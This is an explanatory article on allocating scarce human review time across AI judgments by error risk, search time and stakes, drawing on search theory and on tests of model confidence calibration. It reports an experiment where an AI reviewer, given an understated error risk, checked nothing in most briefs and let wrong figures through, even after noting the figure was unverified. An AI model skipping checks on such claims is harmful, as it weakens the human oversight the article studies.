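# Dividing limited review time between items by difficulty and AI confidence

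## Why equal time for every item wastes review time

In work with AI, human review means that a person looks over a label, answer or decision before anyone relies on it. Some reviewers label raw material, such as photographs or online comments, so that a model can learn from the labels. Others rate a chatbot's answers or check judgments an AI has already made. Each photograph, comment, answer or judgment is one item.

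In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), raters searched the web to decide whether individual sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. Some raters also had an AI assistant that had researched the sentence beforehand. Depending on the version, it displayed search results, quotations from web pages, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. Confidence here means the probability an AI or a person assigns to their own judgment being right. Without the assistant, raters checked about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, one person would need 76 hours to check the study's 1,918 sentences once, while a chatbot can write that many in minutes.

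Human attention is scarce. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) argue that in workplaces generally, once AI makes first drafts easy to produce, the bottleneck moves from producing the work to checking it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as AI systems become more capable than the people overseeing them, especially at machine scale and speed, and they plan to have AI help with supervision.

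The review budget is the total human time available for a set of items, and it need not be divided equally among them. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) describes the alternative in general terms. In the paper, g(x) is the algorithm's error on item x, and f(x, k) is the human error on that item after k units of effort. The planner chooses which items people see, and how much effort each of those gets, to minimize total error within the budget. More effort may reduce human error steeply on one item and hardly change it on another.

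Suppose an AI has judged 100 items and a reviewer has 100 minutes to review them. Each item has an error risk (q), the probability that the AI's judgment or draft is wrong before anyone checks it. The items fall into three groups.

| Items | Error risk (q) | Errors to expect | Minutes under an equal split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 2% | 1.4 | 70 |
| 20 | 15% | 3.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 40% | 4.0 | 10 |

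Without any review, about 8.4 judgments will be wrong. An equal split uses 70 of the 100 minutes on items that contain a sixth of those errors. That is 50 minutes of review for each error present, compared with two and a half minutes per error among the ten riskiest items.

A reviewer usually finds less in the fifth minute on an item than in the first, so at some point it's better to move on. The ten riskiest items therefore don't necessarily need all the time. An uneven split also doesn't always save much. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye and Lyu, 2026) combines AI predictions with a limited number of human labels to estimate quantities. Its uneven split matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one comparison, but only up to 4.5% fewer in another.

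### Speed and accuracy

The less time someone takes over a decision, the more likely it is to be wrong. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the first demonstration for choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer, sorted their answers by response time, and found that accuracy varied with time in an orderly way.

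The usual explanation is that people collect evidence bit by bit and answer once they reach a threshold. A person in a hurry lowers the threshold, which saves time but means more answers are based on a chance run of misleading evidence. The time needed also depends on how quickly the item provides evidence. Modellers call this speed the drift rate, which *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* defines as the mean evidence uptake per unit of time. People collect evidence more slowly from a blurred image than from a sharp one, so they take longer to reach the same threshold.

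Accuracy typically starts at the level of guessing, climbs with more time, and then levels off. Heitz describes this curve with three numbers. The intercept is the time a person needs before doing better than a guess, the rate is how quickly accuracy then improves, and the asymptote is the best accuracy the person reaches.

Items can differ on each of these. A wrong date in a sentence about a famous battle takes a few seconds to look up, so the curve rises almost at once and then goes flat. A claim about what a forty-page contract permits has a long intercept because the reviewer has to find and read the relevant clauses, and a single minute achieves almost nothing. A photograph too dark to make out has a low ceiling, which the reviewer reaches early. Giving each item one minute gives the date more time than it needs and the contract too little, and wastes most of the minute spent on the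 photograph.

The experiments behind these curves mostly concern decisions that take a fraction of a second, with deadlines of 200 to 700 milliseconds in one study that Heitz discusses. Review takes minutes and involves reading and searching, so applying the curves to it is an assumption, though a fairly natural one. The trade-off also compares more time with less time on the same sort of item, so it does not imply that a reviewer's slow answers are better than the quick ones. Heitz notes that errors are sometimes slower than correct responses, and a reviewer may take longer because the item is hard.

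For the checking of AI drafts, Bartolucci and Vivo use a simple version of the curve, in which every further minute catches the same fraction of whatever catchable error risk is left. One number then describes how hard an item is to check. Call it the search time (κ), the average time a reviewer needs to find an error that is there. (Bartolucci and Vivo use the letter κ for the inverse of this, the rate of finding.) If every error is findable, the chance that an existing error is still undiscovered after t minutes is

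e^(−t/κ).

With a search time of one minute, a reviewer finds 63% of the errors in the first minute, 23% in the second and 9% in the third. With a search time of five minutes, the reviewer finds only 18% in the first minute. Bartolucci and Vivo also allow for errors that no amount of review will catch, so the share of errors remaining never falls to zero. Their formula has no intercept to account for initial reading time, so it overstates what a quick look would find in something like the contract, where the reviewer has to read for a while before there is any chance of spotting the mistake.

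### Risk, difficulty, stakes and the value of another minute

Sorting items into easy and tricky ones, and giving the tricky ones more time, combines four separate questions: how likely the AI is to be wrong, how hard the item is for the person, how serious an error would be, and how much another minute would help. The answers often go together, but not always, and assuming that they always do wastes a good deal of review time.

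An item can be easy for a person and still carry a high risk of AI error. Most adults can look at a photograph of three egg trays and work out how many eggs they will hold. Yet Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *HumanSightBench* that, on visual questions people had found easy, the best of eight models solved only 27.5% of the counting items in three tries. They had dropped questions that the models already handled well, so this is evidence that such items exist, but not of how common they are. Because these items have a high error risk and a short search time, a reviewer can catch a likely error in a few seconds.

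In physics, by contrast, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *TheoPhysEval* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of 50 research-level calculations right. Each calculation would typically take a world expert about a day or less. A reviewer who checks an answer by redoing the calculation may spend a whole day looking for an error that is very probably not there.

These are extreme examples, chosen to make the point. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares people and models on a more ordinary set of tasks, 13 kinds of visual puzzle, and finds no detectable association between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. Thirteen tasks are too few to rule out a moderate link. Still, a reviewer's sense that an item is hard looks like a poor guide to whether the AI got it wrong.

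Stakes are a third, separate factor. If one social media post is almost certainly spam and another has a one-in-five chance of being a real threat of violence, most people would want a moderator to open the possible threat first, even though the spam post is more likely to break the rules. Meta, the company that runs Facebook and Instagram, said in November 2024 that it prioritizes posts for review by how severe the potential harm is, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta says that under its earlier system, which worked mainly through user reports, reviewers often spent too much time on low-severity or clearly harmless posts.

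The fourth quantity, the return on time, is how much the next minute of review would reduce the expected harm from errors. It is roughly the harm an error would do, times the risk that one is still there, times the chance that another minute would reveal it and the reviewer could correct it. The return therefore depends on the other three quantities, but it can be close to zero even when all of them are high.

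Ambiguous items are the clearest case of wasted review time. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and two raters have to choose between a reply of 356 words and one of 53. If one rater likes detail and the other likes brevity, they will still disagree after an hour, because there is nothing more to find in the replies. The example comes from the data in *Diverging Preferences*, where Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude that causes such as length, complexity or an unclear request contributed to over 75% of the disagreements they studied.

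Sometimes an item like this has an answer, but the reviewer lacks the information to reach it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that doctors grading AI answers to health questions disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, though it explained only about 3% of the variation. More time with the same incomplete question might not help those doctors, but knowing the patient's age or medication might. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) propose a procedure that adds context when individual raters are unsure what they are looking at. If the raters are each sure but disagree, the procedure has them discuss the disagreement and write a clearer guideline. Chen and Zhang warn that using the wrong remedy can waste the effort.

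Even among items with a definite right answer, the one most likely to be wrong may not be the best one to review next. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer by multiplying its risk of being wrong by how fixable the error is and how much it matters, then dividing by the effort of reviewing it. A reviewer can correct a wrong number straight from the cited table, but someone would have to rework a claim that overstates how far the evidence reaches. The paper gives the wrong number a fixability of 1 and the overstatement 0.09, while counting the overstatement as twice as serious. If both take equal effort to review, a 30% chance of a wrong number scores 0.30 and a 90% chance of an overstatement scores about 0.16. Park and colleagues assumed these weights rather than measuring them, and their score gives no credit for withdrawing a bad answer, which is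 often sensible. Still, the less risky item scores higher whenever the gap in fixability outweighs the gaps in risk and seriousness, so the reversal doesn't depend on these exact figures.

### Whether to look, for how long, and who looks again

Dividing review time means deciding, for each item, whether a person reviews it, for how long, and whether a second, slower reviewer checks it.

Triage here means using the AI's confidence to decide which items a person reviews at all. The items the AI is unsure about, called deferred items, go to a person, and the rest are accepted without review. Triage is only as reliable as the confidence figures, which need to be calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. If an AI is well calibrated, about 85 in 100 of the judgments it makes with 85% confidence are right, and the error risk is 15%. With calibrated figures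 in the example above, a cut-off at 90% confidence would accept the 70 safest items without review, with 1.4 expected errors among them, and leave the reviewer 100 minutes for the other 30.

Reviewers can then decide for themselves how long to spend on an item, or whoever runs the review can set limits. A time floor is the least time a reviewer may spend on an item, which stops people from clicking through the contract in ten seconds. A time cap is the most they may spend, and it stops them from spending a quarter of an hour on the necklace.

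Escalation means sending an item that has had a quick judgment to a second, slower or more expert review. Raghu and colleagues treat a second opinion as simply more effort spent on the same item, which is fair for budgeting because the expert's time has to be counted too. But once a reviewer's accuracy on an item has levelled off, more time from that reviewer is wasted, while a specialist may be able to reach higher accuracy.

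None of these decisions helps much if the reviewer defers to the AI anyway or ignores it on principle. Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI input when one would have done better without it. A rater who agrees with a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone, so Jain and colleagues compare assisted raters with unassisted ones on the items where the assistant was wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting correct AI input when accepting it would have helped. A reviewer who agrees with everything will catch none of the 8.4 errors in the example, whether they have 100 minutes or 1,000, and one who distrusts everything may change some of the 91.6 correct judgments to wrong ones.

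## How long each item should get

The formula for the share of errors still undiscovered, e^(−t/κ), comes from search theory, which Bernard Koopman and colleagues developed for the US Navy during the Second World War. The Navy wanted to know how to divide limited search hours among patches of sea that might hide a submarine. Richardson (1986) recounts in *Search Theory* that others later used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and for unexploded ammunition in the Suez Canal.

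Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, derives the formula for an aircraft that crosses an area along random paths. Each short stretch of the flight covers the same small share of the area, so as long as the target is still hidden, each stretch has the same small chance of revealing it. If B is the probability that the search has already succeeded, the next instant dt adds (1 − B)·dt/κ to it. Solving that equation gives

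B = 1 − e^(−t/κ).

An aircraft that flies in parallel strips does better. Its chance of success rises linearly with the distance flown and reaches 100% when the strips cover the whole area, while a random search of the same length has a 63% chance. Braga notes that real searches generally fall between the two because navigation errors leave gaps and overlaps. Review is probably similar. Someone who ticks off every figure in a table is close to flying in strips, and someone who rereads an essay hoping to notice a mistake is closer to searching at random.

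### When a missed error has a known cost

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies this curve to a person checking an AI's draft. The draft contains at most one error that matters, with probability q. Repairing the error takes R minutes if the reviewer finds it, and dealing with the consequences takes c minutes if nobody does. If the reviewer spends t minutes checking, the expected total cost in minutes is

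t + q·[R·(1 − e^(−t/κ)) + c·e^(−t/κ)].

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute elsewhere. The rate of saving is q·(c − R)/κ at the start, and it shrinks by the factor e^(−t/κ) as the reviewer goes on. The best place to stop is where it has fallen to exactly one minute saved per minute spent, which gives

t = κ·ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

If the error risk is below q†, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best checking time is zero.

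In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600 minutes. The cut-off q† is then 5/590, about 0.85%. A draft with a 2% risk should get about 4 minutes, one with a 10% risk about 12, and one with a 40% risk about 19. Each doubling of the risk adds three and a half minutes, so review time increases with risk, but less than proportionally.

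A reviewer who follows this rule stops when the chance that the draft contains an error the review has missed falls to q†, whatever the initial risk was. If a better AI lowers the initial risk from 10% to 2%, the reviewer saves 8 minutes on each draft, but the finished drafts contain as many errors as before. Errors decrease only if the initial risk falls below q†, or if something lowers q† itself, such as higher stakes or drafts that are easier to check.

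This calculation assumes an ideal reviewer who knows the risk and wants to minimize the combined loss from review time and errors. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* earlier applied the same tradeoff to factory-style inspection, deriving the best working speed for people looking for several types of fault.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A reviewer with 100 minutes and 100 items faces a slightly different problem. The cost of spending a minute on one item is whatever that minute would have achieved on another. Let c now stand for the harm that catching an error avoids, after allowing for the cost of the repair. After t minutes on an item, further review prevents harm at the rate

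(c·q/κ)·e^(−t/κ).

If this rate is higher on one item than on another that is also getting time, moving a little time to the first item reduces the total harm. No such move can help once the rate is the same on every item under review, and once every item left out would start below that rate. Call the common rate λ, the value of the last minute. Then each item should get

t = κ·ln(c·q/(λκ)), or zero if that is negative.

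Koopman's 1946 report to the Navy was confidential, but he published the allocation result in *The Theory of Search* (1957). Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives it for any number of regions and finds the same kind of cut-off, where a region gets no search unless the target is likely enough to be there. The search problem has one target that could be in any of several places, while a batch of AI judgments may contain many errors or none, but the sum to maximize has the same form in both.

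The value of the last minute, λ, isn't known in advance. The usual method, which Richardson describes, is to guess λ, work out the best effort for each place separately, add up the efforts, and adjust the guess until the total matches what is available. A spreadsheet can do this quickly for a batch of review items.

In this example, a reviewer has 100 minutes to check the same 100 AI judgments, and each item has a search time of 2 minutes. Every error does the same harm, so the aim is to miss as few errors as possible. The value of the last minute is about 0.02 errors, and the cut-off is a risk of 3.9%.

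| Items | Error risk (q) | Minutes each | Errors missed with equal time | Errors missed with this rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 2% | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 15% | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 40% | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| All 100 | | | 5.1 | 2.6 |

The rule halves the expected number of missed errors with the same 100 minutes, but it misses slightly more errors among the safe items, which nobody reviews any more.

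Most of the improvement comes from skipping those 70 items. If the reviewer skipped them and split the time equally among the other 30, at 3 minutes and 20 seconds each, the expected number of missed errors would be 2.7. Using the logarithm to set the times lowers that by only about 0.1. Dividing the time in proportion to risk also does fairly well, with 2.8 missed errors. Putting all 100 minutes into the ten riskiest items does much worse, with 4.4 missed errors, nearly as many as splitting the time equally among all 100 items.

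Braga finds a similar pattern in a search of four equally large areas, which have a 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of containing the target. Splitting the effort evenly finds the target 39% of the time, and putting it all into the most likely area finds it 35% of the time. Dividing the effort in proportion to the chances gives 44%, and doing the same but skipping the least likely area gives 45%. Koopman's rule would give just under 46%. Reviewers with only a rough idea of the risks can therefore still get most of the benefit, provided they neither split their time evenly nor spend it all on the riskiest item.

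The stakes affect an item's review time through the product c·q. If two items have the same search time, one with a 2% risk of a mistake that would do ten times the usual harm should get as much time as one with a 20% risk of an ordinary mistake. A few of the 70 safe items might well warrant several minutes for this reason.

The plan also still works if the budget changes halfway through. Engler reports Koopman's finding, for two regions, that if a search fails and more effort becomes available, the best use of the extra effort gives each region the same total as if the searcher had known about it from the start. In the review example, another 30 minutes would add one minute to each of the 30 riskier items. The 70 safe items would get time only once the budget passed about 140 minutes.

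### Why a harder item can deserve less time

Under this rule, harder items should get more time only up to a point, because each minute spent on an item achieves less when the item takes longer to search.

If the value of a minute is fixed and A = c·q/λ, the best time is κ·ln(A/κ). A is measured in minutes and grows with the risk and the stakes. As the search time κ increases, the best time rises until κ reaches A/e, about 37% of A, then falls. It is zero once κ reaches A. In the example, A is about 7.6 minutes for an item with a 15% risk.

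| Search time (κ), minutes | Best review time, minutes | Chance of finding an error that is there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 93% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 74% |
| 2.8 | 2.8 | 63% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.6 | 8% |
| 8 | 0 | 0% |

With a search time of half a minute, the reviewer is nearly certain to find the error quickly and should then move on. With a search time of 8 minutes, the item is just as likely to be wrong, but the reviewer would prevent more errors by spending the time elsewhere. As search time increases, an item should get more review time up to a point that depends on its risk of error, and less after that. For an item with a 40% risk, that point is a search time of about seven and a half minutes.

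The item that gets no review time still has a 15% chance of being wrong, so whoever runs the review may decide to withdraw it or find a specialist who can check it faster. They could also make it easier to check. If a link to the exact passage in the source cut the search time from 5 minutes to 2, the best review time would rise from 2.1 minutes to 2.7, and the chance of catching an error would more than double. Lijo similarly concludes that, for a reviewer with no fixed budget, making an item quicker to check reduces both the number of missed errors and the total loss in minutes, provided the item is worth checking at all.

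### Other curves, early stopping and spoiled answers

The logarithmic rule depends on the exponential curve, which Engler says suits military searches better than mine prospecting or oil exploration. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) solves the allocation problem without assuming that curve, and the searcher still moves effort to wherever the next bit of it achieves most. When Lijo tried one curve with a faster start and one with a slower start, the best checking time no longer grew in step with the logarithm of the risk, and the rate of missed errors no longer stayed constant.

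A slow start changes the advice most. With the long contract, the reviewer finds nothing during the initial reading, so a short review is wasted and the reviewer should either review the contract properly or skip it. With a 15% risk, a search time of 2 minutes and the same value of a minute as in the example, the contract is worth opening only if the initial reading takes less than about 3 minutes. In that case, the reviewer should spend the reading time plus the usual 2.7 minutes.

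A reviewer who works through a checklist without repeating anything also does best to either finish the list or skip the item, because every minute is equally productive until the list is finished. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* treats this case for human inspectors.

The formula for a single draft also assumes that the reviewer sets a length of time in advance and reads on even after finding the error, though most people would stop. Someone who stops at the first error should keep looking until the chance that the draft contains one, given that none has turned up, falls to q†. This makes the maximum time slightly longer for risky items. With Lijo's figures, it is 12.8 minutes instead of 12.3 at a 10% risk, and 21.8 instead of 19.3 at 40%. Missed errors then fall from 0.84% of drafts at a 2% initial risk to 0.60% at 30%, so in this version a better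 AI leads to slightly more missed errors.

Reviewers may also change correct answers to wrong ones. Lijo leaves this out, treating a false alarm as wasted repair time that leaves the draft no worse. Suppose a reviewer spoils 1% of the correct answers they check. Under the equal split, the reviewer finds about 0.55 errors among the 70 safe items and introduces about 0.69, so reviewing them adds errors overall. Counting the new errors, the equal split leaves about 6.0 errors over all 100 items and the uneven one about 2.8. The risk of spoiling answers strengthens the case for leaving safe items alone. Even with unlimited time, a reviewer does more harm than good on items where the AI is less likely to be wrong than the reviewer is to spoil a correct answer.

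### What happens when the reviewer trusts the AI too much

So far we have assumed that the reviewer knows the error risk. Suppose instead that the reviewer of a single draft believes the risk is q/m when it is really q. With m = 10, the AI is wrong ten times as often as the reviewer thinks.

According to the formula, this reviewer stops κ·ln(m) minutes too early. Errors get through at m times the rate they should, m·q† instead of q†. Each extra miss costs c − R minutes, which adds up to κ·(m − 1) minutes per draft. Subtracting the checking time saved leaves a net loss of

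κ·(m − 1 − ln m).

This holds as long as the true risk is high enough for the over-trusting reviewer to do some checking. With a search time of 5 minutes and m = 10, the reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes on each draft, but the total loss, including later consequences, rises by 33.5 minutes. Believing the AI to be ten times worse than it is would add only 7 minutes. Misjudging the risk by a factor of two adds about 1.5 minutes if the reviewer trusts the AI too much and 1 minute if the reviewer trusts it too little, so the risk figures can be fairly rough.

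In October 2026 Lijo reported an experiment that tested some of these predictions. Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the briefs. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Under its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error meant ten hours lost, so a full check was worthwhile whenever the error risk was above 4.5%.

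Lijo first fixed the number of lookups to see how detection grew with effort. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The exponential curve fitted these results somewhat better than a straight line. It can't be quite right here, though, because it never reaches 100%, and a reviewer can finish searching nine lines.

Next, Lijo told the reviewer the true error risk and let it choose how much to check. On average it checked more as the risk rose, in line with the formula, but individual reviews did not follow the formula, and 96% of them used either no lookups or all nine. At a 2% risk, three-quarters of the reviews checked nothing, and from 10% upwards every one checked everything. The model apparently calculated whether a full check was worthwhile and ignored the options in between. This made little difference in the experiment.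 Lijo estimated that a single lookup would have beaten both extremes by less than a minute per brief at a 2% risk and by about four minutes at 5%. People may also simplify the problem. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*, ten subjects followed the ideal strategy in some respects but often used simpler rules.

The test of over-trust used 40 briefs with a true error risk of 30%. When Lijo told the reviewer the true risk, the reviewer always made at least one lookup and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo said the risk was 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the instructions, understating the risk saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and led to 135 minutes of later trouble.

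The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked at a line that exposed it. The false risk figure therefore did harm by making the reviewer check less, not by making it more willing to accept a figure it could see was wrong. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but still checked nothing.

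The experiment tested one AI reviewer and no people. The reviewer's instructions stated the costs, which human reviewers are seldom told. Lijo planted the errors to control how often they occurred, and planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so Lijo could not compare the two kinds. The results support the basic prediction that a reviewer who overrates the AI works faster and misses more. They provide little evidence about the exact size of the loss, or about whether missed errors stay constant as the AI improves, since a full check caught everything.

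### When only the average matters

Sometimes a company only needs overall figures, such as the share of its chatbot's answers that are accurate in each of several subjects, or a product's average customer rating. People then label a sample, and the AI's predictions for the remaining items help to estimate these figures. One wrong prediction hardly changes an estimate, and errors in opposite directions cancel out.

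What matters here is how much the human answers vary once the AI's predictions have explained as much as they can. Call this leftover variance v. With n human labels on a question, the expected squared error of the estimated average is v/n. If the question has importance w and each label costs p, one more label reduces the weighted error by about w·v/n², at a price of p. As with review minutes, the best division makes the return on the last bit of spending equal everywhere, so the number of labels should be proportional to

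√(w·v/p).

This is the Neyman rule, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, whose version dates from 1934. In an example from Ye, Lyu and Tao, one question has a leftover variance of 4 and another has 1. If each already has ten labels, one more label reduces the error by about 0.04 on the first question and 0.01 on the second. The ideal division gives the first question only twice as many labels, even though its variance is four times as large.

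The square root makes this division less extreme than the rule for individual items. Every question gets some labels unless the AI's predictions explain its answers completely. An AI that is always wrong by the same amount can need very little human help. If it rates every product exactly one point too low, a few human ratings reveal the gap, and adding a point corrects the average. But someone who needs each rating to be right, and doesn't know about the gap, would get a wrong rating for every product.

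In practice, the leftover variance is unknown at the start. Ye, Lyu and Tao's method first collects three labels for every question, then repeatedly picks the question where another label should bring the largest improvement, with a bonus for questions whose variance is still uncertain. They tried it on a real survey of 68 questions, using the language model GPT-4.1-mini's predictions of how each respondent would answer.

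The hardest question should get only about three times as many labels as the easiest, because the number of labels should be proportional to the square root of the leftover variance, which differed tenfold between them. On the survey, an equal split came within about 10% of the lowest achievable error, compared with 36% in the simulation with 2,000 labels. This is why the method saved only a few percent of the labels on the survey, but up to about a fifth in the simulation.

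With fewer than about 1,650 labels in total, or 24 per question, the equal split was more accurate on the survey than Ye, Lyu and Tao's method. Questions with only two possible answers caused most of the method's shortfall. If the first few respondents agree, such a question looks easy, and the method moves on to other questions while the estimate is still wrong. The equal split also did better when Ye, Lyu and Tao altered the data to make the questions similarly difficult. Their method did best when the questions differed in importance and cost per label as well as difficulty. In some of those constructed cases, its error was up to 40% lower than the equal split's.

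## Where the confidence figure comes from and how to test it

The running example gave the error risk for each item. In practice, this figure usually comes from the AI. Four common ways to get it are to read the model's internal probability for its answer, ask the model for a percentage, ask the same question many times and count how often the answer stays the same, or compare the answers of several models or people. These methods can give very different results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's internal probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated percentages are not, or the reverse, so testing one provides little information about the other.

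### Calibration and ranking

Suppose an AI gave a confidence of 91.6% on each of the 100 items in the running example. On average, 91.6 of its judgments are right, so it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help a reviewer decide which items to review.

Triage depends on wrong answers having lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting as half. If an AI's three right answers have confidence figures of 95%, 90% and 70%, and its two wrong answers have 80% and 60%, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer has lower confidence in five of them (the exception is 80% against 70%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means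 every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one. Random confidence figures would score 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the AI tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

Halving all five figures would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.83. Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee perfect ranking either. The risks in the running example are exactly right, but their AUROC is only 0.82 because a few errors are among the safest items and many of the riskiest items are correct.

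A reviewer who always checks the 30 least certain items needs only a good ranking. The formula for review times uses the risks themselves, so it also needs calibrated figures. Calibration is easier to fix than ranking. With enough labeled examples, someone can work out that a particular model is right about 80% of the time when it reports "95%", and convert the figures. This conversion keeps the items in the same order, so it can't fix a bad ranking.

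The adjustment may not work on other items, though. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested Jev, a commercial AI judge from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They used a small pilot sample to adjust Jev's probabilities, then applied the adjustment to new items. This made the probabilities fit the results better on one task and worse on two.

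### The model's own probability

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. If the model is asked a yes-or-no question about whether a claim is accurate, the probability of "yes" can serve as the confidence figure without extra computation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier findings that these probabilities are well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

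Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Google stopped providing them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro, that Anthropic has never offered them for Claude, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

Even when the probability a model assigns to its verdict is available, it may carry almost no information about whether the verdict is correct. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini analyse a claim in writing and then give a verdict in a fixed format. On three public sets of items, the verdict had a probability above 0.999 at least 99% of the time. The written analysis has probably already determined the verdict, so the probability mostly reflects whether the verdict follows from the analysis, which it can do even when the analysis is wrong. The AUROC for separating correct verdicts from incorrect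 ones, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.37 on one set and close to 0.5 on the other two. On three open models from the Qwen family it ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, so reviewing the items with the lowest confidence first would have been slightly worse than picking at random.

The same kind of probability sometimes works better. On checks of AI-written text at the job site Indeed, where Qi and colleagues work, it scored 0.995 for grammar and 0.91 for one of the factual checks, but only 0.60 for spotting exaggerated promises.

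Their alternative checks the written analysis for contradictions. It measures how many steps agree with the verdict, how one-sided the findings on individual claims are, and whether the quotations appear in the source. It combines these measures using weights fitted to labeled examples. This raised the AUROC on the three public sets to between 0.72 and 0.91. The AUROC was 0.46 on exaggerated promises, perhaps because an analysis of tone contains little that a program can check against a source.

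### A percentage that the model states

The simplest method is to ask in the prompt for a confidence between 0 and 100. This works with any model, but the figures tend to be too high. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models' answers consistent with one another, cites evidence that modern models are often systematically overconfident and that reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, can make this worse. Earlier studies that Hsiao cites found that the percentages cluster on a few round numbers. If 40 of 100 items have a stated confidence of 95%, no cut-off can separate those 40.

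Hsiao tried to improve the confidence figures by changing the prompt. Ten models judged whether 2,700 pieces of text were faithful to their sources. When Hsiao simply asked for a confidence percentage, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Hsiao then added a warning that the model had been consistently overconfident in the past, and told it to argue for both answers before deciding. The gap shrank for all ten models, to between 3 and 14 points, and nearly all of the improvement came from the warning. The additions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points for the five older models and raised it by 0.7 points for the five newer ones.

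A general warning can lower a model's average confidence without helping it identify which answers are wrong, so a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't by itself mean better triage. Hsiao also compared stated percentages with scores based on word probabilities, using four GPT models that still provided those probabilities. The stated percentages matched human ratings more consistently across clear-cut and subjective tasks on the two newer models, while the word probabilities did so on the two older ones.

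### Agreement among repeated answers

Another method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it answers, and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence figure. If 45 of 50 answers are "B", the confidence is 90%.

Checking whether repeated answers agree can detect random slips, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1's answers agreed at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. The mid-sized version agreed with itself less often and was right slightly more often.

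Some of the agreement was on the option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the answer options for 48 questions, the mid-sized model's majority answer stayed the same in content on only 35% of them. Both models Ding tested this way tended to avoid option D, whatever it contained.

GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, but newer models had a milder version of the same problem. In a small check that sampled ten answers to each of 48 questions, when at least 80% of a model's answers to a question agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time. Ding notes that a few questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make the models look worse than they are.

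Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute, since 50 samples need about 50 times as much as one. Ding calculated that stopping as soon as a consensus emerged would have used 60% fewer samples for the same error rate.

### Disagreement between models or people

Using different models should help with mistakes that one model always makes, provided the others don't make them too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev with three low-priced language models on about 5,000 judgments that people had also made, such as how well an essay or chatbot reply met a given criterion. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the other models' verdicts matched its wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. For a second model of the same type as Jev, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 48%.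 A reviewer who looked only at items on which the models disagreed would have missed nearly all of Jev's most confident errors.

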